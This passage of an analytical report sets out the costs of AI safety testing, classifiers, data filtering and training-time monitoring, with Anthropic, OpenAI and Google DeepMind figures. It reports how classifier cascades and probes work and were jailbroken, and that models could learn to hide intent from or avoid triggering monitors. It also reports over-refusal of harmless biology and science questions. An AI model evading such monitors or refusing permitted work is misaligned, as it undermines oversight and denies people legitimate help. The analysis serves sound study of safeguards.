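The largest published uplift study in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best AI models of the time. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing.

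The study cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per volunteer. The volunteers attended 37 sessions on average, and each hour of their work cost about $84. These figures cover much more than the volunteers' pay, including a secure laboratory and materials. METR, which took part in the study, says a large trial of this kind needed four people's full attention for over a year.

Even at this price, the trial was too small for a firm answer. Only 5.2% of the volunteers with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. The approximate number of volunteers a trial needs in each group is

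*n* = 8.6 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The factor 8.6 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The planned rates require 72 people per group, close to the number in the trial. But if 6.6% succeed without AI and the models double that to 13.2%, each group needs about 350 people. At $12,400 each, 700 volunteers would cost $8.7 million. The real figure would be lower, since much of the cost is fixed and doesn't grow with each volunteer.

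Smaller trials cost less, but their results are less conclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with too few people to produce statistically significant results. Researchers can also test volunteers on computers instead of in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices this way, 47 of them on long coding and design problems. Paying those 47 an assumed $50 an hour for 13 hours each, the longest time allowed, would have cost about $31,000.

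In that study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The two results are compatible, because a model can give the right answer to someone who still can't keep cells alive in a dish. A developer that ran only the cheaper study would have had more reason to add safeguards, whereas the laboratory trial led several experts to lower their estimates of the risk.

One trial can test models from several companies. The volunteers in Massachusetts could switch between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and METR thinks adding another model is straightforward once the volunteers are in place. It proposes running such trials about twice a year, and considers money less of an obstacle than finding people who can organise the work.

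### A full campaign for one model

The table below shows the estimated cost of thoroughly testing one new model for dangerous abilities, based on published figures and assumptions. It separates the work that a developer repeats for each model from materials and studies that can be reused for later models.

| Item | How the figure arises | Cost in $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Running question sets | Ten existing sets at $1,000 each (assumed) | 0.01 |
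| Running agent tasks | About $4,400 per model for nine benchmarks (published), with eight repeats and ten times the tokens (assumed) | 0.36 |
| Running network ranges | Five ranges (assumed), 12 runs on each at $168 (published) | 0.01 |
| Expert red-teaming | 20 specialists for 80 hours at $200 an hour (assumed) | 0.32 |
| Automated red-teaming | 200,000 chip-hours (published) at $2 an hour (assumed) | 0.40 |
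| Testing staff | 20 people for two months at $30,000 a month each (assumed) | 1.20 |
| **Repeated for each model** | | **2.30** |
| New question set | Estimated cost of the Virology Capabilities Test (published) | 0.40 |
| New network range | Five months (published), six people at $30,000 a month each (assumed) | 0.90 |
| Unpublished flaws | Ten (assumed) at $75,000, the middle of the published range | 0.75 |
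| Uplift study | Cost of the Massachusetts trial (published) | 1.90 |
| **New material and studies** | | **3.95** |
| **Total** | | **6.25** |

The EvalEval survey refers to frontier models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. The full campaign would add 6–12.5% to such a budget, and the repeated work alone would add 2–5%. The largest current models may cost much more to train. If the training budget is assumed to be $1 billion, the full campaign would add 0.6%. If three models share the new material, the campaign's cost per model falls to $3.6 million.

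Staff account for over half the cost of the repeated work, so the total depends heavily on how many people a developer employs and how long they spend on each model. It also depends on token budgets, and would rise to more than $9 million if the agent tasks needed another tenfold increase in tokens. Testing several checkpoints would also raise the total. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives prices from several hundred dollars to over $2,200 for a single pass through a software-engineering benchmark, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes.

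None of this includes the cost of delaying a release or building safeguards. In the safety tax formula, the campaign covers only the testing part of *F* and *R*.

### What developers do not disclose

Developers report their test results at length but usually leave out what they spent on testing. Outsiders don't know how many people work on it, what outside testers and specialists are paid, or how much computing goes into failed and repeated runs. OpenAI has given a figure for automated red-teaming, but it covers only one measured part of that work. The $6.25 million estimate could therefore be several times too high or too low.

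Training budgets are hard to compare too, because developers can choose what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported direct costs of less than $6 million left out the training of another model that DeepSeek had used to teach it. Casper and colleagues want regulators to require itemised, auditable reports. They would let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as national-security tests, so that a company doesn't reach a regulatory threshold by testing more. But the reported total could then omit the cost of safety testing.

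### Who can afford the tests

For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, even the full campaign is a minor expense. Government testers have much less to spend. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which planned in June 2026 to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. If CAISI did nothing else, $11 million would pay for almost two full campaigns and $28 million would pay for four. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million and estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for its work on AI readiness.

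The UK has provided more funding. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, though that money also has to cover research and new testing tools. AISI can afford thorough testing, so having only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 limited it more than its budget did.

Academic groups reach the limit of what they can afford much sooner. Testing six models three times each on PaperBench costs more than $150,000, and OpenAI made a cheaper version because many groups could not afford the full one. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) left out large tests of commercial frontier models because of the expense. *FutureSim* (2026) used subscriptions of about $220 a month, and suggests that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. But an ordinary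 subscription gives access only to released models with their safeguards on, so it can't replace a pre-release test.

Independent testers are in a similar position unless someone else pays. A developer can give them free use of a model, which removes most of the token bill but not the cost of staff, volunteers or unpublished flaws. Pooled funding can cover some of these remaining costs. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the large developers, supported the virology test and funded the Massachusetts trial together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit. Such grants make testers more dependent on the companies they test, so the terms matter. In the Massachusetts trial, each funder had one seat on the advisory board and could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

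## How much computing power do safeguards and monitoring use?

Most tests run once per model, whereas filters and monitors run continuously. Published figures for the extra computing power that safeguards and monitoring use range from under 1% to more than 20%, but some are percentages of the computing used to answer the public's requests, while others are percentages of the computing used to train a model or to do one kind of internal research.

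### Filtering requests and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The team wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote sample requests and answers of both kinds, and the team used these to train two classifiers. One checks each request. The other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it and updates its score with every token, so it can cut off a harmful answer partway through without making other users wait for a check of the full text.

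Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that adding classifiers to a model increased the computing used for inference by 23.7% compared with the unguarded model. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

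The system that people spent longest attacking was an earlier prototype, which these figures do not describe. Participants in the main red-teaming exercise spent over 3,000 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. But the prototype also refused far more requests than the later version, which had the 23.7% overhead. Sharma and colleagues tested that later version using automated evaluations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attackers did find one universal jailbreak in the company's bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers.

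### How Anthropic made the filter cheaper

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which is harder to fool because it reads the request and the answer together. This step increased the computing power used by half, because a fairly large model, rather than a smaller one, now had to read the answers.

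The next step was a cascade, in which a light classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The light one can afford many false alarms because it never refuses anything itself. It cost about a third as much to run as the accurate one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the accurate classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the bill for 100 exchanges is

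100 × ⅓ + 10 × 1 = 33.3 + 10 = 43.3

Running the accurate classifier on every conversation would use 100 units of computing power. Together, the two classifiers used 43.3 units. The light one accounted for 33.3 of these, or 77%, so most of the computing power still went to screening harmless conversations. Halving the computing power the light classifier needs would have cut the total by 38%, compared with 12% for the accurate one.

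At this stage, the system as a whole used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from a newer model and better engineering in the accurate classifier, which together cut computing use threefold. The cascade reduced it by a further factor of 1.8.

In the last step, the team replaced the light classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's Gemma models to show how little computation a probe needs. A probe on the version with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Screening therefore adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the accurate classifier, so the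 computation for 100 exchanges fell from 43.3 units to about 5.5, which matches the eightfold reduction that the team reported. When an exchange reaches the accurate classifier, the system combines the classifier's score with the probe's, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

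| Version | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

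The version that uses the least computing power also has the best robustness result, but the vulnerability counts are small. If it were as vulnerable as the previous generation, red-teamers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The team also changed the questions and the bounties between versions. In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found an attack on the newest system that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. Nobody in the bounty programme found one against the two-stage cascade either, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. The results suggest that Anthropic did not give up robustness to save computing power, but they are too limited to rank the last three versions.

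The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of requests in 2025 to a new rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The previous-generation version that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The newest system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. These rates include every flagged request, harmful or not, and don't measure how much a refusal affects the user.

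### What 3.5 means in absolute terms

The 3.5 in the table is easy to misread as an overhead of 3.5%. It means that the new filter uses 3.5% as much computing as the old filter. If the old one added 23.7% to inference, the new one adds

0.035 × 23.7% = 0.8%

This is only a rough check, because the previous generation in the 2026 comparison was not identical to the 2025 system. Anthropic directly estimates an overhead of roughly 1% if the new system were applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4, a large model. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, since the accurate classifier uses the same amount of computing power whichever model it protects. If a model needed a fifth as much computing power as Opus 4 and the filter escalated the same share of its traffic, the overhead would be about 5%.

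This overhead is *c* in the safety tax formula, the computing cost of filtering one request. If answering a request costs one cent, the 2025 filter would add $2.4 million per billion requests, and the 2026 filter about $100,000. The overhead excludes the cost of developing the filter, which belongs in *F*. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier for specialists, the 1,736 hours of red-teaming alone would cost about $350,000, more than running the 2026 filter on three billion requests. A company with few customers might spend more on testing a filter than on running it.

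Google DeepMind has adopted much the same design, in which a probe that uses little computing power flags suspicious traffic and a language model then checks it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research papers, notes that Google DeepMind's system examines only the requests and deals with cyberattacks, a harder field. Known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method the company tried. A filter for hacking may also have to escalate more traffic to the language model, because ordinary security work can look like an attack. If the share escalated rose from 5.5% to 30%, the overhead of a system like Anthropic's would rise from about 1% to more than 5%.

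### Removing dangerous text before training

Developers can also delete dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This adds nothing to the computing power each request uses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured the computing power that filtering requires by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. The filters removed text on related subjects, such as the genetic engineering of viruses, as a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

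The filter built by O'Brien and colleagues is also a cascade. A program first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents in the main training collection passed this stage. In the full design, a small language model then reads the rest and decides which to delete. This second stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computing that went into training, and the researchers estimate that the whole filter used under 1%.

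These percentages count arithmetic operations. In chip time, the filter used about 18% as much as training one model, compared with 1% in operations. It ran for about 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training took about 15,600. The word search runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s may have stood idle for part of the time, and small models often use such chips inefficiently. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the filter cost about $7,200 and training each model cost about $39,000.

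Both percentages should be much smaller for a frontier model. Filtering needs more computing power as the amount of text grows, while training needs more as either the text or the model grows. For a model with 100 times as many parameters trained on the same text, the filter's share of chip time would fall from 18% to about 0.2%. Later models can also reuse the filtered text.

In one of their two filtering approaches, O'Brien and colleagues saved computing by using only the word search and skipping the language model. The word search found 98% of the documents they wanted to remove, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged in their tests were on the unwanted subjects. In the final phase of training, which used more scientific text, the word search alone removed 9.4% of documents. The other approach added the language model in that phase only, which reduced the share removed to 5%.

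On a multiple-choice test of the unwanted knowledge, filtering lowered the score from 53% to about 40%. When the team left out questions that models could answer without reading them, the score fell from 43% to about 34%, where guessing would give 25%. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. A developer whose model can search the web would therefore need computing power for both filtering and classifiers.

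Safeguards may use the most computing power when a developer changes them later. A developer can retrain a classifier while a model is in use, but if it filtered the wrong text out of the pretraining data, it may have to repeat pretraining. Offering an unfiltered version to vetted biologists also takes a second pretraining run. Researchers are working on a training method that avoids the second run by confining the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters, which the developer can delete from the public version and keep in the restricted one.

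Later research also finds that filtering does little damage to other abilities, but it shows that someone can easily reverse its effects. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with proteins instead of words. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Two other recent studies found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. All of these models are tiny compared with frontier models.

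Maiwald and colleagues trained the models further on the missing proteins to undo the filtering. Restoring the largest model's lost performance cost at most about $80 in chip time. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and the skill to use it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Outsiders can't retrain a model that stays on the developer's servers unless they steal it or the developer offers retraining as a service.

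### Monitoring models while they train

OpenAI's estimate for monitoring during training is much higher, at roughly 20%. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest: internal use of frontier models and the largest reinforcement learning runs. In August 2026 OpenAI extended it to two broader categories:

- all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, such as running code
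- all other inference in which Astra uses tools, a requirement that OpenAI added after its August tests of Astra's cyber ability

The rule does not cover pretraining, or a model that answers questions without tools.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The probes inspect the model's internal activity at every token, much like Anthropic's probe, and pass anything suspicious to the later layers, each of which is more thorough and uses more computing power than the last. These layers check the model's tool use, its available written reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting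 a possible problem. In the most serious cases, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The 20% applies to the inference being monitored, which is only part of a training run. In reinforcement learning, inference includes the model's attempts at its tasks but not the later adjustments to its parameters. If the attempts took 70% of a run's computing power, monitoring at 20% would add 14% to the run. OpenAI says the computing power needed for monitoring varies substantially between types of work, so the 20% is an average across them.

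The overhead for OpenAI as a whole depends on how much of its computing falls under the rule. If the monitored inference is 10% of everything OpenAI runs, monitoring adds 2% to the total, and if it is half, monitoring adds 10%. OpenAI did not disclose the share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers.

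When a company is short of chips, monitoring reduces the research it can do instead of raising its spending. If a cluster is already full, a 20% overhead cuts the monitored work it can do to 1/1.2, or 83%, of what it did before. The rest has to wait or move to other chips. This lost capacity is separate from the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, during which OpenAI extended the monitoring and secured its research systems.

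The benefit of OpenAI's 20% is harder to judge than that of Anthropic's 1%. Red-teamers can attack a filter on a public model thousands of times and count their successes, but serious misconduct by a model in training is rare and may be well hidden. OpenAI checks its monitors against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits samples of internal traffic and has red-teamers try to get past the monitors. Its earlier research found that monitoring a model's written reasoning "does not eliminate all misbehavior" and can teach a model to hide its intent.

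### Why one system costs 1% and another 20%

Both companies start with a nearly free scan of the model's internal activity, so almost all of the difference comes from what happens afterwards. For a system with several layers, the overhead is approximately

*s* + *e*₁ × *k*₁ + *e*₂ × *k*₂ + …

where *s* is the cost of the first scan, each *e* is the share of activity that reaches a later check, and each *k* is the cost of that check relative to the work it examines. For Anthropic's filter, *s* is close to zero and *e*₁ is 5.5%. An overhead of about 1% therefore implies that *k*₁ is around 18%: reading an exchange with the accurate classifier costs about a fifth as much as producing it with a large Claude model.

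In a hypothetical example, the same calculation gives a total of 20%. Suppose a reviewer uses half as much computing power as the work it reads, and it reads 30% of activity. That adds 15%. If an investigator then examines 1% of activity, using five times as much computing power as the original work, that adds another 5%.

Such numbers are plausible for agents in training because monitoring them is harder than filtering conversations. Anthropic's filter checks whether a conversation gives detailed help with a few kinds of weapon, which is usually clear from the conversation alone. A monitor for agents has to determine whether an action was authorised. Copying a file may be part of the task or the start of a theft, and a reviewer may have to read hours of earlier activity to find out which.

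The two percentages therefore cover different safeguards on different computing workloads, and one company can have both overheads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates the safeguards in the same way. It lists sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at scale during public use. If a company uses 30% of its computing power for monitored research inference and 50% for serving the public, a 20% monitoring overhead would add 6% to its total computing needs, and a 1% filter overhead would add 0.5%.

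Monitoring may also come to use less computing power. The overhead of Anthropic's filter began at 23.7%, close to OpenAI's present figure, and fell to about 1% within a year. But Anthropic made its largest reductions by letting a probe clear about 95% of traffic, and that may be less safe in training. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that reinforcement learning could teach a model to avoid setting off the probe, and that neither Anthropic's system nor Google DeepMind's addresses this problem. If OpenAI therefore has to keep sending a large share of activity to compute-heavy investigators, its overhead will fall more slowly.

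### Barclays' forecast for the industry

The British bank Barclays turned OpenAI's 20% into a forecast for the whole AI industry. Zhao, in *“AI安全”的市场意义*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the bank expects monitoring to add $44 billion to computing costs in 2027 and $76 billion in 2028. The calculation for 2027 starts from a total of $246 billion before monitoring:

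| Type of computing | Cost in $ billion | Monitored | Extra cost at 20%, in $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 28 | No | 0 |
| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | 104 | All | 20.8 |
| Inference | 114 | All | 22.8 |
| **Total** | **246** | **218** | **43.6** |

Barclays gives the monitored total as $219 billion, and the difference is probably due to rounding. Twenty per cent of that total is $44 billion, which is 18% of $246 billion. The increase is slightly below 20% only because pretraining is exempt.

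The arithmetic is sound, but over half of the extra cost depends on the assumption that the industry will monitor all of its inference. Barclays reasons that almost every model in use in 2027 will be more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Zhao describes OpenAI's rule as covering all reinforcement learning, evaluation and inference for such models. OpenAI's own wording is narrower. For models at Sol's level, the rule covers only training and evaluations that involve tools. It covers other inference only for Astra, and only when that inference involves tools. OpenAI also describes the 20% as a figure for internal research, whereas most of the inference in an industry forecast is presumably for customers.

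The table below varies the share of inference that gets monitoring that adds 20% to computing power, and keeps Barclays' other assumptions. It assumes that the rest gets a filter like Anthropic's, which adds 1%.

| Share of inference monitored at 20% | Extra cost in $ billion | Share of the $246 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Barclays) | 43.6 | 18% |
| 50% | 32.8 | 13% |
| 25% | 27.4 | 11% |
| None | 21.9 | 9% |

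Even the lowest figure may be too high, because Barclays applies the 20% to all post-training, including parameter updates and any training without tools. If only 70% of post-training computing were monitored inference, each of these totals would fall by about $6 billion. Barclays also assumes that every developer will adopt a system as expensive as OpenAI's first version and that the cost will not fall by 2028.

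The bank's assumption still has some merit. Customers increasingly use models as agents, which work through tools, and by 2027 many of those models may be as capable as Astra. An agent that breaks into another company's network does as much damage working for a customer as it does in a laboratory. OpenAI's October post already includes a section on safeguards for outside use of Astra. If developers decide that customers' agents need the same scrutiny as their own, most inference could come under expensive monitoring. Barclays' figure is best read as the cost of that outcome at today's overhead. If developers keep filtering most public traffic cheaply, $20 billion to $30 billion is more likely.

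All of these sums are far larger than the cost of testing. Even a filter that added only 1% to an annual inference bill of $114 billion would cost $1.1 billion a year, about 180 times the $6.25 million estimated earlier for thoroughly testing one model.

Developers could absorb monitoring costs on this scale for a while. Barclays says some AI companies have gross margins above 80% on inference, which means they spend less than $20 to provide the service for every $100 of sales. If monitoring added 20% to a cost of $20, the total would rise to $24 and the margin would fall to 76%. Barclays expects margins to fall gradually to about 65% in the long run as safety costs spread. Costs would then be $35 per $100 of sales, and monitoring at the present overhead would account for only $4 of the $15 increase.

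## How much usefulness is lost to safeguards?

A safeguard can make a model less useful by blocking harmless requests or by making the model worse at the work customers pay for. A company that runs a model on its own servers mostly risks blocking harmless requests, because it can put a filter in front of a fully capable model. A company that publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, can't enforce a filter once people have downloaded them. It has to remove the dangerous ability from the model itself, which may also remove some useful ability.

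### How a small rate becomes many people

Out of a million ordinary requests, Anthropic's 2025 weapons filter would flag 3,800 (0.38%) and the 2026 version 500 (0.05%).

A company's average refusal rate doesn't show whether refusals are spread evenly or concentrated on a few customers. Suppose each customer sends 20 requests every working day, or about 5,000 a year, and 0.05% of all requests are refused. If refusals fell evenly on everyone, each customer would get two or three a year, which few people would notice. If they all fell on 1% of customers, each of those customers would have 5% of their requests refused, or one every working day.

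Real refusals are closer to the second case. Biologists and security staff work daily on the subjects the filters cover, while most other customers rarely mention those subjects.

### Which subjects Fable 5 refused

Refusals can be uneven. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, the practice of training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests. With 20 requests per session, a filter that flagged 0.25% of requests at random would interrupt about 5% of sessions.

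Outside testers found much higher rates on some subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several testing organisations. An anonymous tester ran a smaller experiment, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, with 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of school and university exam questions. Fable's classifiers blocked 43 of the questions, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

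| Material given to Fable 5 | Share refused or sent to a weaker model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | Under 5% | Anthropic |
| Intelligence Index, ten tests of useful work | About 8% of tasks | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Humanity's Last Exam, hard questions from many fields | 9% of questions | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | About 35% of tasks | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
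| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics questions | 0 of 45 | *False-Positive Measurement* |
| Computer security questions | 0 of 15 | *False-Positive Measurement* |
| College medicine questions | 8 of 15 | *False-Positive Measurement* |
| College chemistry questions | 9 of 15 | *False-Positive Measurement* |
| Virology questions | 11 of 15 | *False-Positive Measurement* |
| High-school biology questions | 15 of 15 | *False-Positive Measurement* |
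| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection among giraffes. With 15 questions per subject, the rates are rough, since a true block rate of 82% would still produce 15 blocks out of 15 about one time in 20. But chance can't explain the gap between biology and philosophy. The two cybersecurity results seem to conflict, possibly because exam questions ask about concepts while the classifiers react mainly to practical work such as writing code.

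The usefulness lost to refusals is hard to see in overall scores. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once letting Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable refused and once counting every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93% to 56% and moved Fable from second place to 94th.

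### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get past. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", and the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The alternative was to hold the model back for the weeks or months it would have taken to improve the classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

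The safety tax formula shows why a company might prefer refusals to delay. At the invented prices of $4 million per day of delay and $1 per false refusal, a 30-day delay costs $120 million, as much as wrongly refusing 12% of a billion requests. This calculation assigns the same cost to every false refusal, so it doesn't measure the effect on a biologist who has almost every question refused.

Further work removed many of the refusals. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, asked experts to comment and retrained it, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that in September the company cut cyber safeguard interventions per session by about 60% in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that reduction came from allowing Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

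Patients, students and ordinary programmers gained most. Fable still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises against using even Fable 5.2 for professional biology, and tells people doing security work to expect "high fallback rates".

After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, so by its own account programmers get more false refusals in order to block something attackers could easily get elsewhere.

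Telling users about a safeguard can also increase refusals. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes an Anthropic apology for safeguards that users couldn't see. The company had chosen them because it could target them narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so Anthropic expected to have to make them broader for a while.

### The "safety penalty" for defenders

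Security staff complain that safeguards slow their work. Bianco (2026) makes this argument in *The safety penalty*, written in August for Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco. When a model refuses to decode malware or explain a working exploit, an analyst has to do the work by hand, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

Bianco's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's staff asked their usual cloud model to help investigate, but it refused. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, and the switch delayed their response. The safeguard hindered the people it was meant to protect, although one incident can't show how often this happens.

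Bianco argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can use open-weight models that refuse very little and have closed most of the gap in reasoning. The two parts of this argument are in tension. If open-weight models are nearly as good, defenders can use them too, and the penalty is mostly the expense of keeping one ready. If they are much worse, attackers who rely on them also lose something.

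Attackers who disguise their requests to a hosted model also get less capable help from it. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

The complaint is strongest for organisations without specialists. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and could switch to one at short notice, while a hospital or a small company probably couldn't. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse requests and to have a substitute model ready.

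### Weaker models and vetted access

Anthropic tries to soften refusals by passing blocked requests to an older model. Opus 4.8 takes those on hacking, and Opus 5 takes those on biology and chemistry. If a safeguard flags a share *b* of harmless requests, and an answer is worth *u*₁ from the strong model and *u*₂ from the weak one, the average loss per request is

*b* × (*u*₁ − *u*₂)

With an outright refusal, *u*₂ is zero and the loss is *b* × *u*₁. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. If the two sets of tasks were equally difficult, rerouting lost 23% of the value of a flagged task, while a refusal would have lost all of it. This is only a rough guide, because the difficulty may have differed. In the safety tax formula, rerouting lowers *v*, the value lost with each false refusal, but doesn't change *h*,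 the share of requests affected.

Rerouting also has smaller drawbacks. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Software developers who use Claude through its programming interface get no answer unless they have set up a substitute. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology classifier stops before Claude has written anything.

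The second remedy is vetted access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Vetted access lowers *h* in the formula for the people with the highest rates of false refusal.

Because both versions have the same weights, comparing them isolates the effect of the outer safeguards:

| Benchmark | With looser safeguards | With public safeguards | Loss in percentage points |
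|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding | 60.9% (Mythos 5.1) | 55.8% (Fable 5.1) | 5.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, scientific research | 75.3% (Mythos 5.2) | 74.6% (Fable 5.2) | 0.7 |

The coding loss is about 8% of the Mythos score. The two rows use different benchmarks, so the smaller loss in the second row isn't evidence that the safeguards improved between versions. The loss is far greater in biology and hacking, which aren't the main focus of either benchmark. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers kept the model from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking.

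Vetting helps only the users who are approved. In September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* told biology and chemistry researchers that they were still limited to Opus models for the time being. Access has since widened, but a company responding to a break-in has no time to apply. Each approval also adds a small risk, because an approved user can misuse the model or lose control of an account.

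### The alignment tax

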